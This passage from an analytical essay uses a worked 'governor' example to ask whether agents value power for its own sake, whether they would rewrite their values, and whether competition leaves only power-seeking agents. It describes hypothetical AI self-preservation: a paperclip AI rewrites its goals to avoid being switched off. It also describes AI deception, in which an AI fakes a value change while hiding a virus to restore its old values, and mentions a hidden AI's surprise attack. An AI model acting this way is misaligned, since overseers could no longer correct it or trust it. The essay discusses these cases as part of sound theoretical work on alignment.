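The answers may also be misleading. A model forced to choose between two outcomes it can't compare will still produce a number. Language models learn from human writing, so a mild liking for influence and a dislike of coercion may just reflect what people usually say. A model that picks an outcome in a questionnaire also gives up nothing to get it. The models in the study were much weaker than today's best systems, which may have different preferences.

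Gomez-Martinez and Herz's procedure would avoid some of these problems if researchers adapted it for AI agents. They could find two outcomes that an agent ranks equally, then let it choose between them or leave the choice to another system. Choosing would use part of a budget that the agent needed for another task. An agent that valued power only as a means should always leave the choice to the other system. An agent that valued power for its own sake might do the same if it recognised the test and expected people to give it less power afterwards.

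## Would the agent give up its other values for more power?

An observer could know that the governor wants power for its own sake without knowing whether she will keep caring about the residents. If she could rewrite her own values, she might delete that concern because it gets in the way of her power.

### Judging a change by present values

An agent judges any change to its values by the values it already has, so it will usually refuse to give up its other values for more power. *Preference stability*, an article about artificial agents, illustrates this with Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that he would then kill people, and he now regards those deaths as bad.

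Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects AI systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, because even a subtle change to a system's goals could spoil everything it does later. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the motive to keep one's goals "goal-content integrity". He applies it only to final goals, since an agent should revise its intermediate aims whenever it learns something new.

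The agent judges a change to its values by the values it has now, but those values may sometimes favour the change. A forum user called erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. Perhaps a serial killer is hiding under Gandhi's bed, or Gandhi is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. Gandhi should take the pill if he wants as few deaths as possible and could not bring himself to kill without it, but he should still refuse if he cares above all about not killing anyone himself.

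Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and use them to predict what it will do. A governor who visibly values keeping her word will get better deals.
- Other agents care what its goals are. A donor might pay for a clinic if the governor came to share his religion.
- The agent has a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be someone whom compassion motivates.
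- A goal costs more to store than it is likely to be worth. Once a disease has died out, the governor may do better to forget her special concern for its victims and free her attention for something else.

### Two pills for the governor

The governor has a further reason to change her values, one that Gandhi lacks in the story. Her two values compete, so dropping either might help her satisfy the other.

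Suppose she adds her two values as before, so that U = welfare + k × power, with power counted in officials. If she stays as she is, she expects welfare of 80 and command of 20 officials. A *ruthless pill*, like the treatment described earlier, would delete her concern for the residents, and she expects it to bring welfare of 10 and command of 60 officials. A *selfless pill* would delete her love of power, and she expects it to bring welfare of 100 and command of 5 officials. She scores all three futures with her current function, so she counts the 5 officials even though she would no longer enjoy commanding them.

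| Weight on power (k) | Stay the same | Ruthless pill | Selfless pill | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 105 | selfless pill |
| 1.5 | 110 | 100 | 107.5 | stay the same |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 110 | ruthless pill |

The ruthless pill beats staying the same if 10 + 60k is more than 80 + 20k, which is true when k is above 1.75. The selfless pill beats staying the same if 100 + 5k is more than 80 + 20k, which is true when k is below 4/3. If k is between 4/3 and 1.75, she keeps both values.

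If the ruthless pill brought 80 officials instead of 60, she would prefer it to staying the same whenever k was above 1.17. There would then be no weight at which she refused both pills.

She is more likely to keep both values if her power term levels off. Suppose the term is C × (1 − e^(−power/20)), the same curve as before with a ceiling of C points. She then refuses both pills for any C between about 49 and 220. The top of that range is about four and a half times the bottom, compared with only 1.3 times for the range from 4/3 to 1.75. The range is wider because her first 20 officials now matter more to her than the next 40, which makes some of each value more attractive than a lot of one.

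But a low ceiling can lead her to delete her love of power. At C = 30, the ceiling that stopped her from abandoning the province for 5,000 officials, she scores staying the same at 99, the ruthless pill at 39 and the selfless pill at 107, so she would take the selfless pill.

Would this show that she never really wanted power for its own sake? *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* discusses a similar question, whether being willing to delete a concern is a good guide to whether the concern is morally significant. Its example is hay fever. People with an untreated pollen allergy have to care about pollen, though pollen has no moral importance.

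Willingness to take the selfless pill is a poor guide to whether a value is terminal. With k at 1, the governor takes the pill even though she counts losing 15 officials as a loss of 15 points. Someone with hay fever who stopped caring about pollen would lose nothing they want. A selfless pill that left welfare at 80 and still cut her officials to 5 would distinguish the two cases, because the governor would refuse it whenever k is above zero.

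### Why not simply act ruthlessly?

If the governor would rather have welfare of 10 and 60 officials, she could presumably govern ruthlessly without taking the ruthless pill, so it is unclear why she would take it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) raises the general form of this puzzle. An agent can apparently adopt whatever behaviour best serves its present values while keeping those values.

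They answer that changing one's values can itself be part of the best behaviour, because other agents may respond to the change. A party boss might give the governor 40 more officials only if she truly stopped caring about the residents, and he might be able to tell whether she had. The ruthless pill could also help if she lacked the nerve to close a clinic while she still cared about its patients. If neither is true, the pill offers her nothing, however much weight she gives to power, because she could already choose the same results without it.

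Miller and colleagues hold that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. They think this will usually be the case only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe what it values. In their opening story, an AI system wants only paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

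New values can also help an agent bargain. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them would hate to accept less than $80, and the other knows this, the first will probably get $80. But if both felt this way, they would both get nothing. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related case, in which an agent deters attacks by coming to value revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off.

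A visible commitment to honesty isn't always useful, however. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong leaves, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids only the fields. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals weakness. If the agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, an agent that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows can lie always loses 10.

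The examples show that an agent can gain by changing its values, but they are only stories and small games, so they can't establish how often this would happen. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have little reason to change its values.

For the governor, this kind of pressure may favour the residents. Most people would rather give power to someone who cares about them, so if they could see the ruthless pill's effect on her, she might end up with fewer than 60 officials. They might also trust her more after the selfless pill. If they let her keep all 20 officials, she would score 100 + 20k with the selfless pill and 80 + 20k without it. She would then give up her love of power, however strong it was, because she would lose no power by doing so.

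She would do even better if she could fool people into thinking she had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might really adopt new values but hide a computer virus that later restores the old ones. With its new values, the AI would not want to change back, so it would spend resources searching for the virus. Others would look for hard-to-fake evidence that the change was real, and their suspicion would make changing less worthwhile.

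### Two approved changes that end badly

An agent can approve each change to its values and still end up with values it would have rejected at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips forming an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a third, powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Peace would allow so many more thumbtacks that both agree. The first AI now wants to get rid of paperclips, though it approved both changes by the values it had at the time.

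The same can happen to the governor without any threats. Suppose k is 1.5, so she scores her present life at 110 and refuses the ruthless pill. Her party wants a more ambitious governor, so it offers to pay for a clinic that will raise welfare to 82 if she lets it raise k to 2. By her present values, this scores 82 + 1.5 × 20 = 112, so she agrees. With k at 2, she scores her new life at 122 and the ruthless pill at 130, so she takes the pill. By her original values, the result scores 100, which is less than the 110 she started with.

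If the governor had foreseen the second offer, she would have scored the first at 100 and refused it. Miller and colleagues propose another possible protection for an agent that can't foresee such offers. Whenever it changes its values, it also acquires a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its earlier values. The governor could then become fonder of power but would still refuse the ruthless pill. But allies may trust such an agent less, because its old values still influence what it becomes and might one day lead it to erase the new ones.

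### Whose power would it be?

So far, the governor has counted all 60 officials that the ruthless pill would bring toward her own power. If she values option power, which doesn't depend on what she wants, this makes sense as long as she believes the person giving the orders after taking the pill would still be her.

Own-goal power is less straightforward because it could mean two things. If it means her ability to satisfy the values she has now, the 60 officials would count for little, because the woman in charge of them would not use them for the residents. If it means her ability to satisfy whatever values she has at the time, the officials would count, but she would also have a reason to replace values that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. A pill that made her want only a life of prayer would give her nearly perfect own-goal power, like the monk's.

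This resembles *wireheading*, in which an agent that keeps a record of its progress towards a goal tampers with the record instead of pursuing the goal. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that increases its count of games won without playing any. Miller and colleagues think we should say that such an agent never had the goal we attributed to it and wanted a high number all along. Similarly, a governor who took the prayer pill for the sake of own-goal power would get what she valued, a match between what she wanted and what she could have.

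Even with option power, she may doubt that someone with such different values would still be her. Suppose she counts each official under her changed self as a fraction s of one under her present self. The ruthless pill then scores 10 + 60sk and the selfless pill scores 100 + 5sk.

| Credit for her changed self's power (s) | Takes the ruthless pill if k is | Takes the selfless pill if k is |
|---|---|---|
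| 1 | above 1.75 | below 1.33 |
| 0.5 | above 7 | below 1.14 |
| 0 | never | below 1 |

She never takes the ruthless pill if s is one-third or less, because 60 officials would then count for no more than the 20 she has now. An agent that identifies itself with its values is therefore less likely to give them up for power.

People usually identify someone by their body and memories. The governor would have the same face, name and office after the pill, so she would probably set s close to 1. Bostrom suggests that it might make more sense to tell software agents apart by their final goals, since they could copy themselves, swap memories and download skills. For such an agent, surviving would then largely mean keeping its goals. But each pill leaves the governor with one of her two values, so even this standard doesn't settle whether she survives it.

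A power term also changes what kind of successor an agent wants. An agent that wants only paperclips does best with successors that share its utility function. But if the governor trained a deputy to have her utility function, the deputy would want power for himself. She would do better with a deputy who cared about the residents and about her power, or with one who did not value power at all.

An obedient deputy could replace the ruthless pill. Omohundro considers an AI whose designers have given it a revulsion to changing its own code, and suggests that it might build other agents to do what it can't do itself. Similarly, a governor who couldn't bring herself to close clinics might appoint someone ruthless to do it. She would gain officials and still care about the residents, but her concern would leave them no better off.

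### A pill that makes her more intelligent

Nick Land has proposed a version of the murder pill thought experiment in which Gandhi, unlike in the original, doesn't know exactly what the pill will do. It would greatly increase his intelligence but might also change his values, perhaps radically. He can't predict how, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning behind the change. Land treats the choice as an answer to whether there is anything we trust above intelligence to guide us. He thinks that refusing the pill is self-contradictory and that, historically, nobody can keep refusing it.

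*Book review Xenosystems*, a review of a collection of Land's blog posts, explains that he calls the drive to reflect and improve oneself, which includes thinking about one's own values, the "will-to-think". Land regards the alternative as deliberate stupidity, which would probably lose in a fight. The review partly agrees, arguing that human values apply meaningfully to the real universe only after people have elaborated and modified them by thinking.

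A reader of the review objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of thinking lead to correct conclusions in philosophy.

The objection matters more for some agents than others. Suppose the intelligence pill would bring the governor welfare of 100 and 40 officials if it left her values unchanged. It has a chance q of deleting her concern for the residents, which would leave welfare of 10 and 60 officials. With k at 1.5, the two results score 160 and 100, and her present life scores 110. She takes the pill if 160 − 60q is more than 110, so she accepts any risk below 83 per cent. The colleague who cares only about welfare scores the results at 100 and 10 and his present life at 80, so he accepts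 only risks below 22 per cent. She accepts a much higher risk of losing her concern for the residents because she would still have power if that happened.

Now suppose they could take a slower course of study, which would bring welfare of 90 and 30 officials without any risk to their values. She would score the course at 135 and take the pill only if the risk were below 42 per cent. His limit would be 11 per cent. A safe third option therefore halves the risk that each will accept, as we would expect from the objection.

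Someone replied to the objection by saying that the pill is unrealistic, but that ordinary thinking also makes people smarter and changes their values. The objector answered that thinking doesn't always change people's values. Some people study the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have. The objector thought these people were overconfident, but took them as evidence that we don't yet know whether correct thinking would change a person's values.

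### Changes that nobody chooses

Habit, accident and other people's influence can change an agent's values without its consent. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent never judged the new goal to be better. The argument that agents protect their values shows that they have a reason to prevent such changes, but not that they can.

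Suppose the governor's k is 1.5 today, but holding office makes her fonder of power, as Mill would expect, and k rises by 5 per cent a year. After four years it is 1.82, and she will accept the ruthless pill that she now refuses, though she never decides to value power more. If she foresees this, she can act now to prevent it. By her present values, taking the pill would be a loss of 10 points, so, ignoring discounting, she would support a term limit that prevented this even if it reduced welfare by up to 10 points. If k instead fell by 5 per cent a year, she would accept the selfless pill after three years.

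The governor may have no good way to stop the drift. *Preference stability* notes that a less advanced agent might not understand how changes to itself would turn out. It would want to improve itself while keeping its preferences intact, but it might not know how. The governor is in this position if the experience that makes her a better administrator also makes her fonder of power.

People often seem untroubled when their values drift. Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what they value, so an apparent change in their values may only be a change in their beliefs about them. But he also describes people who willingly change the values themselves. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. They may want to become a person who loves someone in that way, or want the experience of being a parent,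 which includes that change. Similarly, someone may enter politics to open clinics, knowing that politicians tend to grow fond of power. That person can weigh the risk against the clinics before accepting it.

Learning can also change an agent's values in ways that its old values don't cover. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and then finds out that heaven doesn't exist. A power term could fail in the same way. Suppose the governor has measured her power by the number of officials who carry out her orders, and the province replaces half of them with software. She has to decide whether a program that obeys her counts as an official. Her utility function doesn't settle this, because it was never defined for programs, and her answer will determine how much power she thinks she has.

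## Does competition leave power as the only value that survives?

Even if the governor's values never change, a rival who cares only about power might grow faster than she does and eventually push her out. If this happened everywhere for long enough, the only agents left would be those that want nothing but power.

### Nick Land's argument

Omohundro lists aims that are useful for almost any goal, including self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and acquiring resources. Land, who proposed the intelligence pill, claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*). He is arguing against the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. Roko proposed that we adopt Omohundro's aims as ends in themselves, but Land expects them to prevail whether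 or not we do.

Land supports the claim by saying that every terminal value nature has produced began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion. Pollack finds this plausible, since altruism, loyalty and love may all have evolved because they helped our ancestors spread their genes. But this origin doesn't show that the original means are the only real purposes. A mother's love for her child may have begun as a means of spreading her genes, but she wants the child to do well even if there will be no grandchildren. Through evolution, the child's welfare has become a terminal value for her, much as Mill thought money becomes one through habit. If nature makes terminal values in this way, we should expect many of them.

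Land's other argument is that an AI improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that other goals hold back. In April 2026, a writer posting as lumpenspace restated this argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The writer concedes that a very intelligent agent need not share human morality, and that an agent wanting only paperclips could exist, but argues that agents whose goals already involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open should be more likely to survive a long competition than agents that want something else.

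Agents that pursue power directly have an advantage because keeping a narrow goal takes extra work. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep the idea of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep caring about paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident in its training. It also has to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable, while holding off rivals that pursue power directly. lumpenspace thinks this extra work is trivial on a human scale but could decide a contest for the whole reachable universe.

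Stated for agents in general, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents with different values compete for resources over a very long time.
2. An agent that serves any value besides power grows more slowly than one that doesn't.
3. Agents that grow faster eventually displace those that grow more slowly.
4. So in the end only agents directed at power remain.

Even if every step of the argument is right, the survivors may not value power as the governor does, because competition this harsh favours whatever behaviour grows fastest, regardless of motive. If she leaves authority unspent because she enjoys having it, she will grow more slowly than a rival who spends all of his to gain more. An agent that loves intelligence can also fall behind, because it may keep thinking when it would do better to build another factory.

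The fastest growers may not even be very intelligent. A reader of the essay pointed out that ants do extremely well, and that huge numbers of simple agents might beat a few clever ones if they could reproduce with few resources and copy one another's methods. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

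### Losing a race and sharing a mind

The argument is about which agents survive. It doesn't show that one agent can't have both power and welfare as terminal values. It relies on agents being able to have both, because an agent has to serve another value before it can fall behind for doing so.

Some of Land's writing suggests the stronger claim. In a 2026 discussion of the essay, one critic read him as saying that intelligence has to be a terminal goal and that therefore nothing else can be. The critic asked whether Land was assuming that goals exclude one another, perhaps because of competition, and thought this principle was false and that the essay gave no good argument for it. But the critic accepted that many goals require a mind that keeps growing. For example, two people who want to be friends forever may also want to keep developing so that they stay interesting to each other, while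 still wanting the friendship.

Another commenter, who likes Land's work, answered that Land's claim is weaker than this. A system becomes intelligent only if it keeps choosing to think, so its drive to think has to be strong enough that no other drive overrides it, but that drive doesn't have to be terminal. If an AI devoted to paperclips chooses more paperclips over more intelligence, its intelligence stops growing. The commenter admitted that this account doesn't fit well with an AI that improves itself until near the end of the universe and only then starts making paperclips.

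This answer gives up the exclusion principle, since it allows an agent to have other terminal values as long as thinking comes first. Even that condition seems too strict. A governor might study six days a week and visit clinics on the seventh. She puts another value ahead of thinking on that day, but she still becomes more intelligent, only a little more slowly. Whether she can safely accept the delay depends on her competitors.

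Land's own list may also leave room for other values. A reader of an earlier collection of his posts observed that self-preservation can include almost anything, depending on what the agent counts as itself. If the governor wants to preserve herself as someone who makes sure the residents do well, she can do so only by looking after them.

### Values that shift as an agent learns

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written at length about Land, takes a position between his and the orthogonality thesis. In its strong form, the thesis treats goals and intelligence as independent, like two lines at right angles. Land describes a diagonal instead, and Taylor suggests that this might mean all agents' final goals converge as the agents become more intelligent. She rejects both views. On her own view, which she calls *obliqueness*, intelligence changes an agent's values but doesn't make all agents'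 values the same.

One of her reasons is that a new theory of what exists can leave an old value without a clear meaning, as happened when software replaced half of the governor's officials. Another is that people realize, by thinking, that some distinctions they have been drawing don't match any real difference. For example, someone who believes that staying the same person means keeping the same atoms may learn that atoms of the same kind are physically indistinguishable.

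Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. Suppose the governor thinks that a flood has a probability of 0.2. Her deputy thinks the probability is one-third, but he cares half as much as she does about anything that happens in a flood. She weights outcomes in a flood by 0.2 and outcomes in dry weather by 0.8, while he weights them by 1/6 and 2/3. Both ratios are one to four, so the two always make the same choices. Since learning changes beliefs, Taylor doubts that we can identify the agent's values as a separate part that learning doesn't change. She considers this argument weaker than her argument that only very intelligent agents come close to having a utility function.

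Taylor's very rough guess is that the truth lies three degrees away from Land's diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what that figure would measure. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these subjects, replied that as long as advanced agents don't all end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they have. If Taylor is right, both of the governor's values will change as the governor learns, and she will have to rethink what counts as welfare and what counts as an official. But Taylor's view doesn't imply that power will be the only value left.

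### How much a small cost adds up to

Whether competition removes the governor's other values depends largely on how much they slow her down. Suppose she and a rival run administrations of equal size, and each would grow by 10 per cent a year if it reinvested its whole surplus. The rival reinvests everything. The governor spends 1 per cent of her surplus on clinics, so her administration grows by 9.9 per cent. After n years, his is larger than hers by a factor of

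(1.10/1.099)ⁿ

This is about 1.1 after 100 years and 2.5 after 1,000 years. The table shows what happens if she spends more.

| Share of surplus spent on clinics | Her growth rate | Rival's relative size after 100 years | Rival's relative size after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 2.5 | about 9,300 |
| 50% | 5% | 105 | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

If the race went on forever, using any fixed share of her surplus for things other than growth would reduce the governor's share of the total towards nothing, so Land's conclusion holds in that limit. But growth at this rate can't continue forever. If she and her rival had each started with a single atom, they would together need all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe after about 1,930 years, and the speed of light would slow them down long before then. Even if nothing slowed them, the rival would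 be 5.8 times as large as the governor after 1,930 years, so she would still have about 15 per cent of the total. If she had used 10 per cent of her surplus in this way instead of 1 per cent, she would have less than a ten-millionth.

An agent can also lose share without being pushed out. After 100 years, the governor who spends 1 per cent has about 48 per cent of the total instead of half, but her administration is about 12,600 times its original size and can do far more for the residents. Once the resources run out, if her rival can't take what she has, she can spend her share on clinics without falling further behind. If he can, her safety depends heavily on how much larger he is. A rival 1.1 times her size might not dare to attack, but one 105 times her size probably would.

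### Growing now and spending later

The governor could keep pace with her rival for 100 years by reinvesting everything, as her rival does, and then spend it all on the residents. If her administration starts at size 1, she would have about 13,800 to spend at the end. Spending 1 per cent of her surplus each year, and everything she had left at the end, would give the residents less, about 12,700 in total.

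Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, based an argument on two imaginary civilisations that start colonising space at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out machines that travel to a star, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. The Eudaimonians' machines also carry instructions to start producing happy lives once there is nowhere left to colonise.

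These instructions would add very little to what the machines must carry anyway. Shulman supposes they might take up a billionth of a machine's memory and slow its journey by a trillionth. In the time it took the Locusts to travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The gap also can't grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach.

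Robin Hanson, an economist whose work Shulman was discussing, agreed that this could succeed but noted that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. It also takes patience. If the governor's discount factor is 0.9, a unit of resources she reinvests will grow to 1.1 units next year, which is worth only 0.99 units to her now. She therefore prefers to spend it on clinics at once, and falls behind.

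The right kind of liking for power could help the residents here. If a resident puts a weight of 0.05 on own-goal power, she becomes more patient, and the reinvested unit is worth 1.04 to her now. She then keeps pace with her rival and spends later, provided that growth eventually stops and she doesn't wait forever. If she instead loved unspent authority strongly enough, she would also wait, but she might then refuse to spend anything when the race was over.

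### When an agent can't copy its rival

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general form of Shulman's reply in 2019. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that a group of humans could match any strategy that an AI with alien goals and equal resources might use to gain influence over the long-run future. The humans could decide later what to use that influence for. Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and the AI controls 1 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and copy its strategy. By symmetry, all 100 competitors should expect equal shares, so humans would keep 99 per cent.

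Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not know how to build powerful AI systems that share their values. Several others would apply to the governor:

- She has people to protect. Her rival can threaten the residents, but she can't threaten anyone he cares about.
- Her rival may not mind if everything is lost. In Christiano's example, agents with 1 per cent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent can't copy this strategy.
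- She wants some things soon. If humans put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the distant future while the AI puts in everything, the AI's 1 per cent could bring it about 10 per cent of the influence.
- Her values may be harder to spread. It might be easier to win people over to a simple slogan than to a complicated set of concerns.

Christiano still considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop them. One reader objected that the majority would first have to know about the danger. An AI that stayed hidden could kill everyone in a single surprise attack, before they had any reason to strike first.

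The problems on this list come mainly from what the other value is, rather than from having more than one value. Diamonds don't need food or protection, and nobody has to deliver them by a certain date. A governor who valued power and diamonds could therefore copy almost anything her rival did, but the governor who values power and the residents' welfare can't, because the residents can suffer while she builds up her strength.

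### A rival that only wants to grow

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He used "goodness" to mean things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak. He distinguished several worries that people tend to treat as one.

One worry is that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI. Carlsmith thinks this is true in the long run, but it doesn't mean that human values will lose. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard still protects what the parents value. AI systems could likewise do the work in service of human values. A different worry is that it may be harder to make an AI pursue goodness than something easily measured, such as clicks on a website. Carlsmith sets this problem aside to ask what competition would do even if engineers solved it.

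Competition could still be wasteful, as in an arms race, or when the governor and a rival each recruit supporters only to stay ahead of the other. The remedy is an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier to keep. The governor and a rival who wanted diamonds could each promise to spend 1 per cent of the surplus on what they valued. Both would then grow by 9.9 per cent a year, and neither would fall behind.

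The harder case is a rival like Shulman's Locusts. Carlsmith imagines a locust arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips would gladly join an agreement to stop such burning, because it needs galaxies to make paperclips from. The locust wants to burn them, so it would gain nothing from the agreement. It might accept a border to avoid a war that would slow it down, but it would not slow down just to prevent waste.

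Good agents may have other handicaps. They may refuse to lie, cheat, or use methods that cause great suffering, and they may devote more resources than their rivals to keeping their values from drifting. When a listener questioned how general the problem was, Carlsmith conceded that it is slightly unfair to choose the most dangerous rival from every possible set of values. Real competition may never produce a locust. But he expects some pressure in that direction, because an agent may gain an advantage each time it starts to value something useful for its own sake.

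He also asked how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need spaceships and great intelligence, so they would not be mindless. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, and it might be as varied as an ecosystem. Even so, he thought the chance that such a world would be terrible was high enough that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

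Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require much control over competition, at least where values like the locusts' are concerned. But such control frightens him too. He compared it to Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A government strong enough to stop locusts from arising could also become a tyranny, or end discovery and growth.

One reader thought Carlsmith had overstated the danger, because defence probably beats attack in space. The distances are so great that whoever reaches a galaxy first could hold it with a small part of its resources, unless an attacker sent far more. The reader gave this about an 80 per cent chance, and so estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

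A good defence protects only what an agent has already reached, so the estimate also depends on who gets there first. If the Eudaimonians are slower by only a trillionth, as Shulman supposes, they should reach about half of the galaxies, and locusts would have little advantage. But locusts could still get there first if good agents stopped to think before setting out. The same reader also allowed that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets, and that there may be about a 40 per cent chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. If someone could, a single reckless agent could ruin the future for everyone, however good their defences were.

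### If somebody wins

A competition can also end because one agent wins it. If the governor gets far enough ahead to disarm all her rivals, she can spend as much as she likes on clinics, because nobody is left to overtake her. Similarly, an agent that wanted paperclips could make as many as it liked once it had won, so its values would have to survive the competition only until then.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. lumpenspace replies that the winner still has to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, all of which takes a great deal of intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that the winner will go on needing power as a means. If the governor has to spend 90 per cent of her resources on staying in control, she can spend the other 10 per cent on clinics, and no rival will be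 left to punish her for it.

lumpenspace also doubts that a real AI system could keep its goal fixed for so long, since today's systems are untidy products of training. Shulman is more confident, because computers can compare several copies of the same instructions. If each copy has one chance in 1,000 of containing a particular error, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about three times in a million. This protects a goal from accidents. It does nothing to prevent the changes that Taylor describes, which come from the agent's own learning.

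The essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One is that AI systems able to modify themselves protect their original goals and don't drift towards seeking more options. Another is that agents seeking intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complicated environments. Researchers could look for both in simulated competitions, though a short simulation would reveal little about small disadvantages that take thousands of generations to matter.

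### If nobody wins

Endless competition might still leave more than one kind of agent. In his December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points to plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in the same water, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything. When a species becomes common, other species also benefit more from specialising in countering it, which reduces its advantage.

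Biologists illustrate this with a game between hawks, which always fight, and doves, which always back down. Suppose two governors want the same district, which is worth 4 points. A hawk takes it from a dove without a fight, and two doves get an average of 2 points each. When two hawks fight, the winner gets the district and the loser loses 10 points, so they average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 points each. If a share h of all governors are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7h and a dove averages 2 − 2h, which are equal when h is 0.4. Hawks do better and become more common when they are fewer than 40 per cent of governors, but above that share they fight one another so often that doves do better, so neither type disappears.

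Millidge also argues that competition created many of the values that people fear it will destroy. Groups whose members help one another tend to beat individuals who fight alone, so humans evolved affection, kindness and anger at cheats. Humans are better evidence against Land than a thought experiment, because competition produced them and they still have terminal values besides power, such as wanting their friends to be happy for the friends' own sake.

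Whether it would do so again depends on conditions that Millidge sets out. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with one another, and the ability to communicate, remember past behaviour and punish cheats. Their computing power also has to be limited. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would pay, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to. AI systems might also merge instead of cooperating, or one might become so powerful that it could ignore the rest. Millidge stresses that it would have to be stronger than all the others together, not just stronger than any one of them.

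Even when these conditions hold, they protect only agents that have some power of their own. In a discussion of the talk, one reader observed that humans have learned to treat other humans of similar power well, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. The residents of the province are in a position similar to that of the animals. Several competing governors would have good reason to keep their promises to one another, but if the residents can neither help nor harm them, competition gives the governors no reason to open a clinic. To get one, the residents need a governor who wants them to do well for their own sake and is able to act on it.
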